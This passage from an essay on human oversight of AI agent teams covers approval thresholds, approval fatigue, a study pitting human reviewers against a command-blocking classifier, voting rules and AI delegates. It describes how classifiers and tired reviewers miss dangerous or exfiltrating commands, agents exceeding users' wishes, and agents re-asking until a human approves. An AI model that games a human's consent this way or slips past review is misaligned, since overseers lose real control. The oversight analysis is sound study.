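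Irreversibility matters because a mistake in an action that can't be undone can't be corrected later. If an agent rewrites a file and the old version is still available, an engineer can review the change the next day, but her review of an email to every customer is useful only before the agent sends it.

Accountability is one reason to ask a human, because somebody has to answer for the result. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that scientists who hand research tasks to AI are still responsible for how the work is done. But a team can abuse this reason by asking someone to approve a decision mainly so that she takes the blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people in that position. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people need to know enough about it, see what it does, have control over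 it and have enough time to intervene. An engineer who has only an "approve" button is accountable in name but can't prevent much.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

Each question takes up someone's time, so having a ground for asking isn't enough. Let p be the chance that the person changes the decision, g the gain if she does, and c the cost of asking. The team pays c every time but receives g only in a fraction p of cases, so it should ask when

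p × g > c.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two values for p. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. With c = 1, asking is worthwhile when g exceeds 1/0.03, or about 33, for a command and 1/0.39, or about 2.6, for a plan. If each question takes a minute, rejecting a command has to save more than about 33 minutes on average, and rejecting a plan more than about 2.6 minutes.

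However, plans take longer to read. If a command takes ten seconds to read and a plan takes ten minutes, the thresholds become about 6 minutes for the command and 26 for the plan. Asking about the plan is then better only if correcting it saves much more work than correcting a command. It often will, because the agents haven't yet built anything on the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that every rejection is an improvement. In the game that scalex.dev describes, 45% of players blocked a routine command that clears out old program files before a new build. If a share w of rejections are mistakes and each costs h, the condition becomes

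p × [(1 − w)g − wh] > c.

If a third of the rejected commands were fine and blocking each of those cost 5, a correct rejection would have to be worth more than 52.5, instead of 33.

The 3% is also an average, and commands differ widely. An engineer may object to deleting customer records perhaps once in a hundred requests, but if that objection is worth 10,000 times the effort of asking, the expected benefit of each request is still 100 times the effort. So the team should estimate p and g separately for each kind of decision.

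The time a person spends reviewing the agents' work counts toward c, as well as the time it takes to click. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. A good summary can greatly reduce the review time. For another task in the fly laboratory, the lead researcher plots the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that the analysis has gone wrong.

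### Approval fatigue

A reviewer's chance of catching a bad decision also depends on how many requests she has already seen, because her attention declines as they pile up. This decline is called approval fatigue. Users' settings in Claude Code are better evidence of it than the 97% approval rate for commands, since most of the commands were probably safe. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A protocol that requires approval too often may therefore end up with no human review at all.

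In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people with a classifier, an AI model that reads each proposed command and allows or blocks it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which aspect of their behaviour was being measured. They approved or rejected an agent's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

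Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
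|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People stopped 15% of the commands the classifier also blocked, but just 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on only six catches, but it gives no sign that tired reviewers make up for the classifier's weaknesses.

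Fatigue raises the threshold in the rule for when to ask a human. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that reading each command takes ten seconds. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands, asking her saves time overall only when a dangerous command would cause more than 16 hours of work. If she catches only 5% when tired, the threshold rises to 56 hours.

### What the study leaves open

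Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

More important for a mixed team, a reviewer can recognize a "clearly dangerous" command without knowing anything special about the case, so the experiment measured attention far more than contextual judgement. The classifier's weakness is closer to one of contextual judgement. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what employees wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a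 user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Data from real use also favour the classifier, though less decisively. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

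In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. He notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists classifier review as the default for sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor, but the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

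People can do much better than 13.6% when they expect trouble. In a game described on scalex.dev, players missed only about a third of the threats across 409,000 decisions. They knew to look for threats, and roughly a third of the commands were threats. Yet 64.7% approved a command with the familiar name "npm run analyze", even though the log above it showed that the command would send data to an outside server. Asking people for approval less often may restore some of their attention, but it doesn't ensure that they read the evidence.

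### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

Even a rested reviewer may have lost the skill to judge the work she reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes this likely. Agents produce more material than people can follow, so reviewers rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Reviewers also lose practice because they do less of the underlying work themselves. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that reviewers scrutinize even less.

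Evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. In a 2025 study reported in Communications of the ACM, doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies saw their detection rate for precancerous growths fall from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it. In a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) found that expert judgement dulled, an effect they call "intuition rust". Reading a scan and approving a software release are different tasks, but both depend on noticing when something looks wrong. The last step, in which training on careless approvals makes agents worse, is a hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues derive from known problems with training on human feedback.

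Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think at important moments. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind.
- Better-chosen requests save attention. The team decides in advance what needs approval, and the agent presents related changes together.
- Monitoring shows whether reviewers are still paying attention.
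- Training includes regular work without AI, so that people stay able to judge the agents' output.
- Breaks, rotations and shifts limit how long anyone reviews at a stretch.
- Well-designed roles go to people who have the relevant expertise, don't benefit from an approval and have no output target that penalizes careful reading.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while its plan is still unfolding. Some usage data do suggest that people adapt. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted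 it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Automated checks address part of the argument, because they don't tire and they greatly reduce the number of approval requests. OpenAI reports that its programming agent Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than in manual mode. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgement. On present evidence, a team should use software to look for recognizably dangerous commands and have people decide questions of context, consent and value.

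If software handles all the routine requests, the engineer gets less practice, and the few that still reach her are difficult. Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. An automated checker may also make the same mistakes as the agents if it runs on a related model. Anthropic hides Claude Code's explanations from the classifier to reduce the risk that they lead it to a bad decision. But the classifier doesn't see the agent's search results either, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. A team that adopts automated checks therefore needs Mitchell and colleagues' training remedies more.

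### Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility

The release team can start by asking how bad the result of each kind of decision could be and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | The agents decide and keep a record, as when they reword an error message | Software checks first, and the agents ask if the instruction is unclear, as when they delete old test data |
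| High stakes | Software checks first and an engineer reviews soon afterwards, as when 1% of customers get the update | An engineer decides beforehand, as when the update deletes customer records |

Claude Code already sorts actions in a similar way. Anthropic explains that reading a file needs no check, and neither does editing one inside the project, where users can review changes in the project's saved history. Commands that could do more damage go to the classifier. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

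The team could build its own version in six steps:

1. List the kinds of decisions that the agents make, with the worst plausible result of each. Count one as reversible only if somebody has tested the way back and can use it before the harm spreads. The team can withdraw an update in minutes, but it can't recover data that the update has already leaked.
2. Judge connected actions together. Editing a script looks harmless and so does running it, but the pair can send passwords to a stranger.
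3. Place each kind of decision in the table. Then move it towards human review if it involves conflicting values or if somebody must answer for it personally.
4. Ask as early as possible, preferably about the plan, and state which fact or value the agents need from the person.
5. Name someone who has the relevant knowledge and the authority to say no, and set a default in case she doesn't answer. When 20 professionals did a data-science task with an AI agent, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that those who delegated more finished more of it but were likelier to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to examine the agent's work.
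6. Record how often people change each kind of decision, what that gained and how long it took, and use these figures to update p, g and c. If people almost never object to some harmless kind of action, stop asking about it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives similar advice for automated reviewers, which is to redraw the boundary of what agents may do freely when too many mundane actions need review.

Even a well-sorted list of requests can turn into a routine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that review has become automatic:

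- Reviewers take less and less time while their approval rate stays the same.
- They spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.
- They disagree with the agents less often as a session goes on or as the work gets harder.
- They don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- They miss errors that the team has planted on purpose.

A high approval rate alone isn't on the list, since OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, also approves about 99% of the actions it sees. Falling disagreement is ambiguous too, because the agents may have improved. Teams can resolve the ambiguity by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, provided that approving one has no real effect. Ten planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 20%, but not one who catches 17% from one who catches 5%, because the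 expected catches are then 1.7 and 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. For example, an engineer who knows that the team times her reviews can leave a request open for five minutes without reading it.

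## Recording preferences when people are inconsistent or absent

Suppose the release team has three options: release the update to everyone (A), release it to a tenth of the customers (B) or hold it (C). At four o'clock the first engineer ranks them A, B, C. At five she ranks them B, A, C and goes home without explaining the change. The software that collects the ballots now has two different rankings from her, and she isn't there to ask.

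### Four things that look alike

The simplest explanation is that she meant to enter the same ranking twice and dragged an option to the wrong place. Or her judgement may be noisy: A and B seem about equally good to her, so which one she puts first varies from hour to hour. Or she may have changed her mind because she learned at half past four that the payments specialist was on a plane, and a small release would limit the damage if payments broke.

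The fourth possibility is a cycle, which can occur even when each member ranks the options consistently. When the team combines the rankings, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Anyone who looks only at the totals might think the members are inconsistent.

It matters which of these has happened, because a team that mistakes noise for a change of mind lets its decision depend on when it happened to ask. If the team instead averages away a real change of mind as though it were noise, it loses the contextual judgement it wanted from the engineer.

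### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers measure inconsistency by asking the same people the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, in shuffled order so that people were less likely to recognize them. The 52 people in the larger study departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three hard pairs. Only five of the 52 made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

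The inconsistency fits noisy judgement between nearly equal options and doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

Other studies found higher rates. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), 142 people chose between pairs of lotteries on two occasions. For 48 of the 91 pairs, more than 30% of the people switched their choice, yet the group's totals stayed stable. Such switches mostly cancel out in a large electorate, but they may not in a team with two engineers.

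In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, so asking people how strongly they feel helps a little.

Over longer periods, people's answers can differ because of both noise and real changes in their preferences. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses a US survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer, though only 7.5% moved by two or more levels on the four-level scale. A financial crisis had struck in between, so many of those who changed their answers may have had good reasons.

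A contradiction rate can sound worse than it is. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a two-way question with probability s, independently each time. Two of her answers then match with probability

s² + (1 − s)².

A match rate of 68% corresponds to s = 0.8, so someone who contradicts herself in about a third of repeats may still have a usual answer that she gives four times out of five.

### Handling a slip

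The usual protection against slips is a confirmation screen. In the larger kidney study, a window named the chosen patient, and people had to click to continue or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the hard pairs. Slips therefore explain little of the instability in that study, unless people clicked through without reading.

People are bad at noticing when a record of their choice is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then give their reasons on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed 91% of the swaps, and many praised details of a response they had rejected.

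The engineer would probably do better, since "release" and "hold" are easier to remember than two unfamiliar passages of text. But Wu's page showed only one of the two responses. A safer confirmation screen would list all three options in the recorded order. The engineer should also be free to correct a slip without giving a reason until her software sends her vote to the others.

### Handling a noisy judgement

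Repeating the question detects noise and reduces it. If s = 0.8, the majority of three answers matches the person's usual view 89.6% of the time. The software needs the third answer only when the first two differ, so it asks 2.32 questions on average. The extra questions are worth her time when her vote decides the outcome and the decision is hard to undo.

The team has to decide in advance how many times to ask her, and keep to that number whatever she answers. Suppose she usually answers "hold", and the agents ask again each time she does but stop as soon as she says "release". They will get a "release" within three attempts 48.8% of the time, even though her view has never changed. An agent could do this without bad intent, by reporting new test results and asking each time whether she is ready.

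The team also learns little from repeating a question if she remembers her last answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues therefore recommend asking at different times, with different wording and with the options in a different order, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They study the ratings that companies collect from people to train language models. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers that people construct on the spot, and from answers by people who have no opinion but feel obliged to give one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

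One suggestion is to exclude answers from people who have no opinion, or to give those answers less weight. That is reasonable with hundreds of raters, but in the release team it could remove half of the human vote. The team can instead offer "no preference" on the ballot, so that the engineer doesn't have to invent a view. If she has a weak preference, her vote should still count in full, with a note that it was a close call.

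Asking a question repeatedly can't reveal that two people understand it differently. If one engineer takes "ready" to mean that the tests pass, and the other takes it to mean that the support staff are prepared, each will give the same answer every time and they will keep disagreeing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy is to ask a better question. The team could ask separately about the tests and the support staff.

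### Handling a change of mind

When the engineer's answer changes, the software can prompt her to say what has changed since her last one. A reason alone is weak evidence, since Wu's participants explained choices they hadn't made. A new fact that somebody can check is much better evidence. If she writes that the payments specialist boarded a plane at half past four, the team can confirm it, and the other members may want to reconsider too. She may still be right if she writes only that B "just feels safer", but the team can't distinguish this from noise.

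If an engineer changes her vote, the team shouldn't reject the change just because her reason is vague, since the vote is hers. But it must prevent both votes from counting. If some members count her first vote and others her second, she has the same effect as a Byzantine member who sends different votes to different people, however good her reason. Her software should therefore keep her ranking as a draft she can edit, and send one final version when voting closes.

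AI agents need the same treatment, because they can't reliably report their own votes either. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see its earlier reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when it could see only the label of its choice. Ordinary code should record each agent's vote, so that nobody has to ask the agent.

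### When consistent rankings form a cycle

Suppose the team has grown to nine members, who submit these ballots:

- Four rank A over B over C. They want the update out and would accept a partial release.
- Three rank B over C over A. They want a small trial and think a full release is reckless.
- Two rank C over A over B. They would rather hold, but if there has to be a release, they don't want two versions running at once.

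Nine members can each rank three options consistently and still produce majorities that form a cycle. For example, A can beat B by 6 votes to 3, B can beat C by 7 to 2, and C can beat A by 5 to 4. To detect a cycle, the software checks whether some option beats every other one head to head. If none does and there are no ties, the majorities form a cycle. Asking the members to reconsider would be a mistake, because none of them has made an error. The team needs to choose a rule for picking a winner in such cases before it sees the ballots.

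Counting victories doesn't help, since each option has won one contest and lost one. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, proposes a method that also uses indirect victories:

1. For each pair of options, count how many ballots rank the first above the second.
2. Look for paths from one option to another, such as from A to B to C. A path is as strong as its weakest step.
3. For each pair, compare the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other. The option with the stronger path ranks higher.
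4. The winner is the option that no other option beats in this way.

| Pair | Strongest path for the first option | Strongest path for the second option | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 (the smaller of 7 and 5) | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 (the smaller of 5 and 6) | B |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 (the smaller of 6 and 7) | C to A: 5 | A |

A wins, followed by B and then C. This ranking goes against the narrowest of the three majorities, the five members who would rather hold than release in full.

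Schulze proves that this ranking never contains a cycle, that an option which beats every other option head to head always wins, and that adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the result. The last property matters when agents can write twenty versions of a proposal in a minute. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, adopted the method in 2003, and Schulze counts more than 200 organizations that now use it.

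In any cycle, a majority prefers some other option to the winner, so no method can satisfy every majority. That proof may not satisfy the five members who would rather hold. But holding differs from the other options because it leaves things as they are, so the team could add a rule that a release must beat holding directly. A would then drop out because it lost to C, the option to hold, by 5 to 4, and B would win because it beat C by 7 to 2. Such a rule suits decisions that are hard to undo.

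### How one changed ballot affects the result

If one of the four A-B-C voters switches to B-A-C, A beats B by only 5 to 4. The strongest path from A to B then has strength 5, as does the path from B to A through C, so A and B tie. C still can't win, because B beats it. If a second voter makes the same switch, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so B wins outright and there is no cycle.

Noise can easily cause a switch of this kind. Suppose the four voters find A and B a close call, and each departs from their usual order 13% of the time, as people did on the hard kidney choices. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. The software can check for this risk by changing one ballot at a time and recounting. If a single change would alter the winner, it should ask all nine members to confirm their rankings. Asking only the members whose changes would help one side would bias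 the result.

Ties can remain even then. Schulze proposes breaking them with the ranking of a randomly chosen voter, as *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) explains. After the first switch, five of the nine ballots put A above B, so A would win the draw with probability 5/9. The team has to draw once and record the result for everyone, so that all the servers act on it.

### Delegates for people who are away

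An absent engineer submits no ballot at all. One remedy is a delegate, an AI agent that speaks, bargains or votes for a particular person. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where such agents discuss political and ethical questions on behalf of their users. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user in an informal chat and saves what seems important in a memory, which is a free-text document.
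2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient.
3. It writes a short opinion from the memory. If the user sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews them on that topic.
4. It reads the other opinions, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements.
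5. The platform applies the Schulze method to the rankings, and the winner becomes the group's current consensus statement.

New statements keep arriving while most users are away, so older rankings soon become incomplete. The platform completes them by inserting each new statement at the median rank. If an agent has ranked four statements, the new one goes below its top two and above the other two. The agent can change this position the next time it runs.

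This starting position is close to neutral. On each such ballot, two of the four older statements rank above the new one, so the new statement can't beat all four head to head until at least one agent ranks it higher. But it can immediately beat a statement that most agents dislike, even though nobody has compared the two yet.

The platform recalculates the winner after every new statement or edit. Low and colleagues call this "lazy consensus" because participants don't have to be present at the same time. The group also never commits to a winner, since later edits can replace it. That is fine for a statement on a website, but a release team using this design would have to freeze the rankings at some point and commit to the winner.

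### Whether the delegates sound like their users

Low and colleagues couldn't directly measure how faithful the agents were, so they measured how much the opinions within a discussion resembled one another. They used cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as two texts become closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. Because these scores compare different users' opinions, they don't measure how close an opinion was to its own user's view.

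They still suggest that the language model's own habits affected the opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive either. The evidence for interviews is weaker, because only 33 opinions followed one, and people may choose to be interviewed on topics where they hold unusual views. But a topic interview takes little effort, and an engineer about to leave for the night could spend five minutes telling her delegate what she thinks of this particular update.

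Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a simple model of why delegates converge. If θ is the person's preference and μ is what the AI would assume about anyone, the delegate expresses on average

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose the team is deciding what share of customers should get the update. One engineer wants 0%, the other wants 100%, and the model's default is 50%. With λ = 0.6, their delegates ask for 20% and 80%. The disagreement has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 60, although neither engineer has moved.

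In this model, explaining oneself takes effort, so people reveal only as much as seems worthwhile. People on opposite sides of the AI's default reveal more, because each wants to offset the other's influence, while people on the same side tend to leave the explaining to each other. Two engineers who both want to hold may therefore tell their delegates too little. The model covers only two people and one preference, and no experiment tests it, but the team can guard against the problem by requiring a topic interview from each engineer.

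### Why corrections and changes of mind look the same

Habermolt's users can edit anything their agent produces, including its memory, opinions and rankings. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform's own service, only 8 had ever revised one. This doesn't show that the rest were satisfied, because many may never have looked, and Wu's experiment suggests that people who do look can fail to notice a view that isn't theirs.

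The platform emails each user weekly to prompt a review. A language model scores the agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the email lists the riskiest first. But the model scores each action by comparing it with the stored memory. If the agent misunderstood its user in the interview, the memory and its actions will reflect the same mistake, and the comparison won't reveal it.

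When users did object, they often found their agent's claims too strong. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The platform stores the edited text as the user's current view, but it doesn't record whether the original wording was wrong from the start or the user had since changed their mind.

If the agent was wrong, its contributions to similar discussions are probably wrong too, and somebody should find and fix them. If the user has changed their mind, the earlier contributions were accurate when the agent made them, and only discussions that are still open need updating. In both cases, Habermolt changes the memory for future use and leaves past contributions as they are. Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they make an edit, whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their mind. They also want the memory to consist of separate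 items, each linked to the contributions it influenced, so that a correction can be applied to all of those contributions.

The release team can do both from the start. The delegate's notes might include an entry such as "no full releases when the payments specialist is away". If each vote lists the entries it was based on, the engineer can correct that entry and see every vote that depended on it.

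### What a faithful delegate has to reproduce

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue against testing a delegate by whether it says exactly what the person would have said. They consider this test too strict, because differences in style don't matter, but also too lenient, because small errors in single replies can add up over several rounds of discussion.

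Their target is the outcome. Let ω be the group's decision when the person takes part, and ω′ the decision when the delegate takes her place. Both can involve chance. Let Q give each participant's payoff from a decision, and let L measure the difference between two sets of payoffs. The delegate's error is then

max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)]),

where E is the average over chance and the maximum covers all the decision procedures and payoffs under consideration. A perfect delegate has an error of zero.

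The maximum is important in the definition because a delegate's faults show only under a procedure where its vote can change the outcome. If all the other members want to hold, a delegate that votes at random leaves the outcome unchanged and looks perfect. A team that tests a delegate on past decisions should therefore include close ones.

Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write criticisms in place of people in group discussions. They used data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. In those discussions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticized it, and the mediator revised it. When trained models wrote the criticisms, the estimated payoffs were about the same as with the real ones, whether the models replaced one person or the whole group. Untrained models did clearly worse.

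The result covers only one step, since people still wrote their own opinions at the start. Another model estimated the payoffs, and nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues intend such delegates for simulations that help design decision procedures, and they advise against using them to replace people who are accountable for a decision.

Even a perfect delegate couldn't match every answer a person gives, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans and compared the simulations with the participants' answers to a long social survey. When the participants answered the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

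| Source of the predicted answer | Share of answers it matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A simulation based on age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| A simulation based on a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| A simulation based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
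| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a demographic profile and the person's own consistency. They didn't improve predictions of how people would act in economic games with real money. A vote on a release also has consequences, so the survey figures may overstate how accurately a delegate would vote on someone's behalf.

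A delegate that learns from a single conversation also picks up that day's noise. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session of the kidney study. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, and models of two different people on about 73%. Models of the same person disagreed partly because people are inconsistent and partly because one session gave the models too few answers to learn from. Even models of an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules agreed on only 89% of choices. Several short interviews on different days would help with both problems.

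### Following wishes or serving interests

A faithful delegate reproduces a person's mistakes along with her judgement. Political theorists have long debated whether representatives should do this. They call a representative who follows people's wishes a delegate and one who serves their interests a trustee. An AI delegate, in the wider sense of the word, could be built to do either.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two with four language models and 100 invented American voters. In one condition, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In the other, it estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit that voter in the short and the long term, and chose the option with the higher value of

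α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit.

A second version of the trustee made estimates for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, they moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested questions they moved towards the model's default position when it wasn't representing anyone. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and the share of GPT-4o's votes that matched its default rose from 63% to 83%.

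The first result supports trustees less strongly than it seems to. On every question with an expert consensus, the models' defaults already agreed with the experts. The trustees may have reasoned better about each voter's interests, or they may have voted their own view in both cases. Since the voters were invented, nobody could say which votes would have served them.

For the release team, this is a good reason to have delegates follow people's wishes. If the engineer has said that she opposes full releases on Fridays, her delegate should vote against this one even if it calculates that she would benefit from it. It can send her the calculation and let her decide. If the delegate instead votes based on its own calculation, her vote may end up reflecting the language model's preferences, which the team's five agents already represent.

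### A direct vote displaces the delegate's

An engineer who comes back online before voting closes should be able to vote for herself, even if she has delegated her vote. *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes a voting platform where people can delegate their votes to others they trust, but a direct vote always takes precedence. She doesn't have to cancel the delegation first. Her representative's vote no longer includes hers, and the delegation applies again next time.

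Votiverse also lets people pass on the votes they have received. If Alex delegates to Beth and Beth delegates to Carlos, Carlos's vote counts as three. If Beth votes directly, she casts Alex's vote as well as her own, and Carlos has only his. When people delegate to one another in a circle and none of them votes, the platform treats them all as abstaining. In the release team, this would happen if each engineer named the other as her fallback and both went to sleep. Passing votes along also concentrates power. If the first engineer delegated to the second, and the second to an AI agent, that one agent would cast both engineers' votes.

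The same rule works when the representative is an AI agent, but the software has to apply it before anyone counts the votes. Each engineer gets one ballot. Her agent can fill it in provisionally, she can overwrite it, and the software sends a single version when voting closes. If both could send votes, some members might count hers and others the agent's, with the same danger as when she changes her mind halfway through.

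Being able to overwrite a vote is of little use to someone who doesn't know the vote is happening. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI delegates for people who own shares through investment funds and rarely vote on company decisions. When the fund manager Vanguard let such investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible opted in. The delegates would notify investors of each vote, with an explanation, so that they can correct misunderstandings or update their preferences. For a vote on a release, the notice has to arrive before voting closes.

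It is safer not to let a delegate's vote satisfy the rule that every release needs an engineer's vote. A delegate that runs on the same language model as the agents may make the same mistakes, and it can't take into account what the engineer would have noticed this evening. Her delegate's vote can count towards the five that a decision needs, but at least one engineer should still have to vote in person.

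## Negotiating a proposal that people and agents can accept

Negotiation lets a team change the list of options instead of just voting on it. If an engineer objects to a full release because nobody can repair payments tonight, an agent could propose releasing everything except the changes to payments. All seven members may prefer this to the options on the ballot, which were a full release, a partial release and holding.

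### Fallbacks, ranges and concessions

The proposals a member will accept depend on their fallback value, which is what they get without an agreement. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every side prefers to its fallback. A concession is a move to a proposal that is worse for the side making it and better for another side.

Suppose the members are negotiating what share of customers gets the update tonight, and if they can't agree, they hold the update and the share is 0%. An engineer wants 20% and dislikes going over as much as going under, so she prefers anything between 0% and 40% to holding. Three agents want 60% and prefer any release to holding. The bargaining range is therefore every share above 0% and below 40%. Below 20%, both sides would gain from a larger release, so they only have to bargain over shares between 20% and 40%.

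Averaging the two sides' positions can produce a proposal outside this range. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, describe a mediator program that repeatedly picks two groups, proposes a compromise and lets each member vote on whether to join. The compromise is the average of the two groups' positions, weighted by group size. With three agents at 60% and one engineer at 20%, the weighted average is 50%, which she would refuse. Even the unweighted average, 40%, would leave her no better off than holding. A mediator therefore needs to know what each side would accept as well as what it would like best.

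### A sequence of messages that ends

The release team could negotiate in five steps:

1. Propose. A member sends a numbered option that is specific enough for the servers to carry out.
2. Object with a reason. Another member names the part she can't accept and the fact or value behind her objection.
3. Amend. Any member can answer the objection with a new version. Acceptances of the old version don't carry over.
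4. Accept. Members say which numbered versions they could live with. This isn't yet a vote, so they can accept several.
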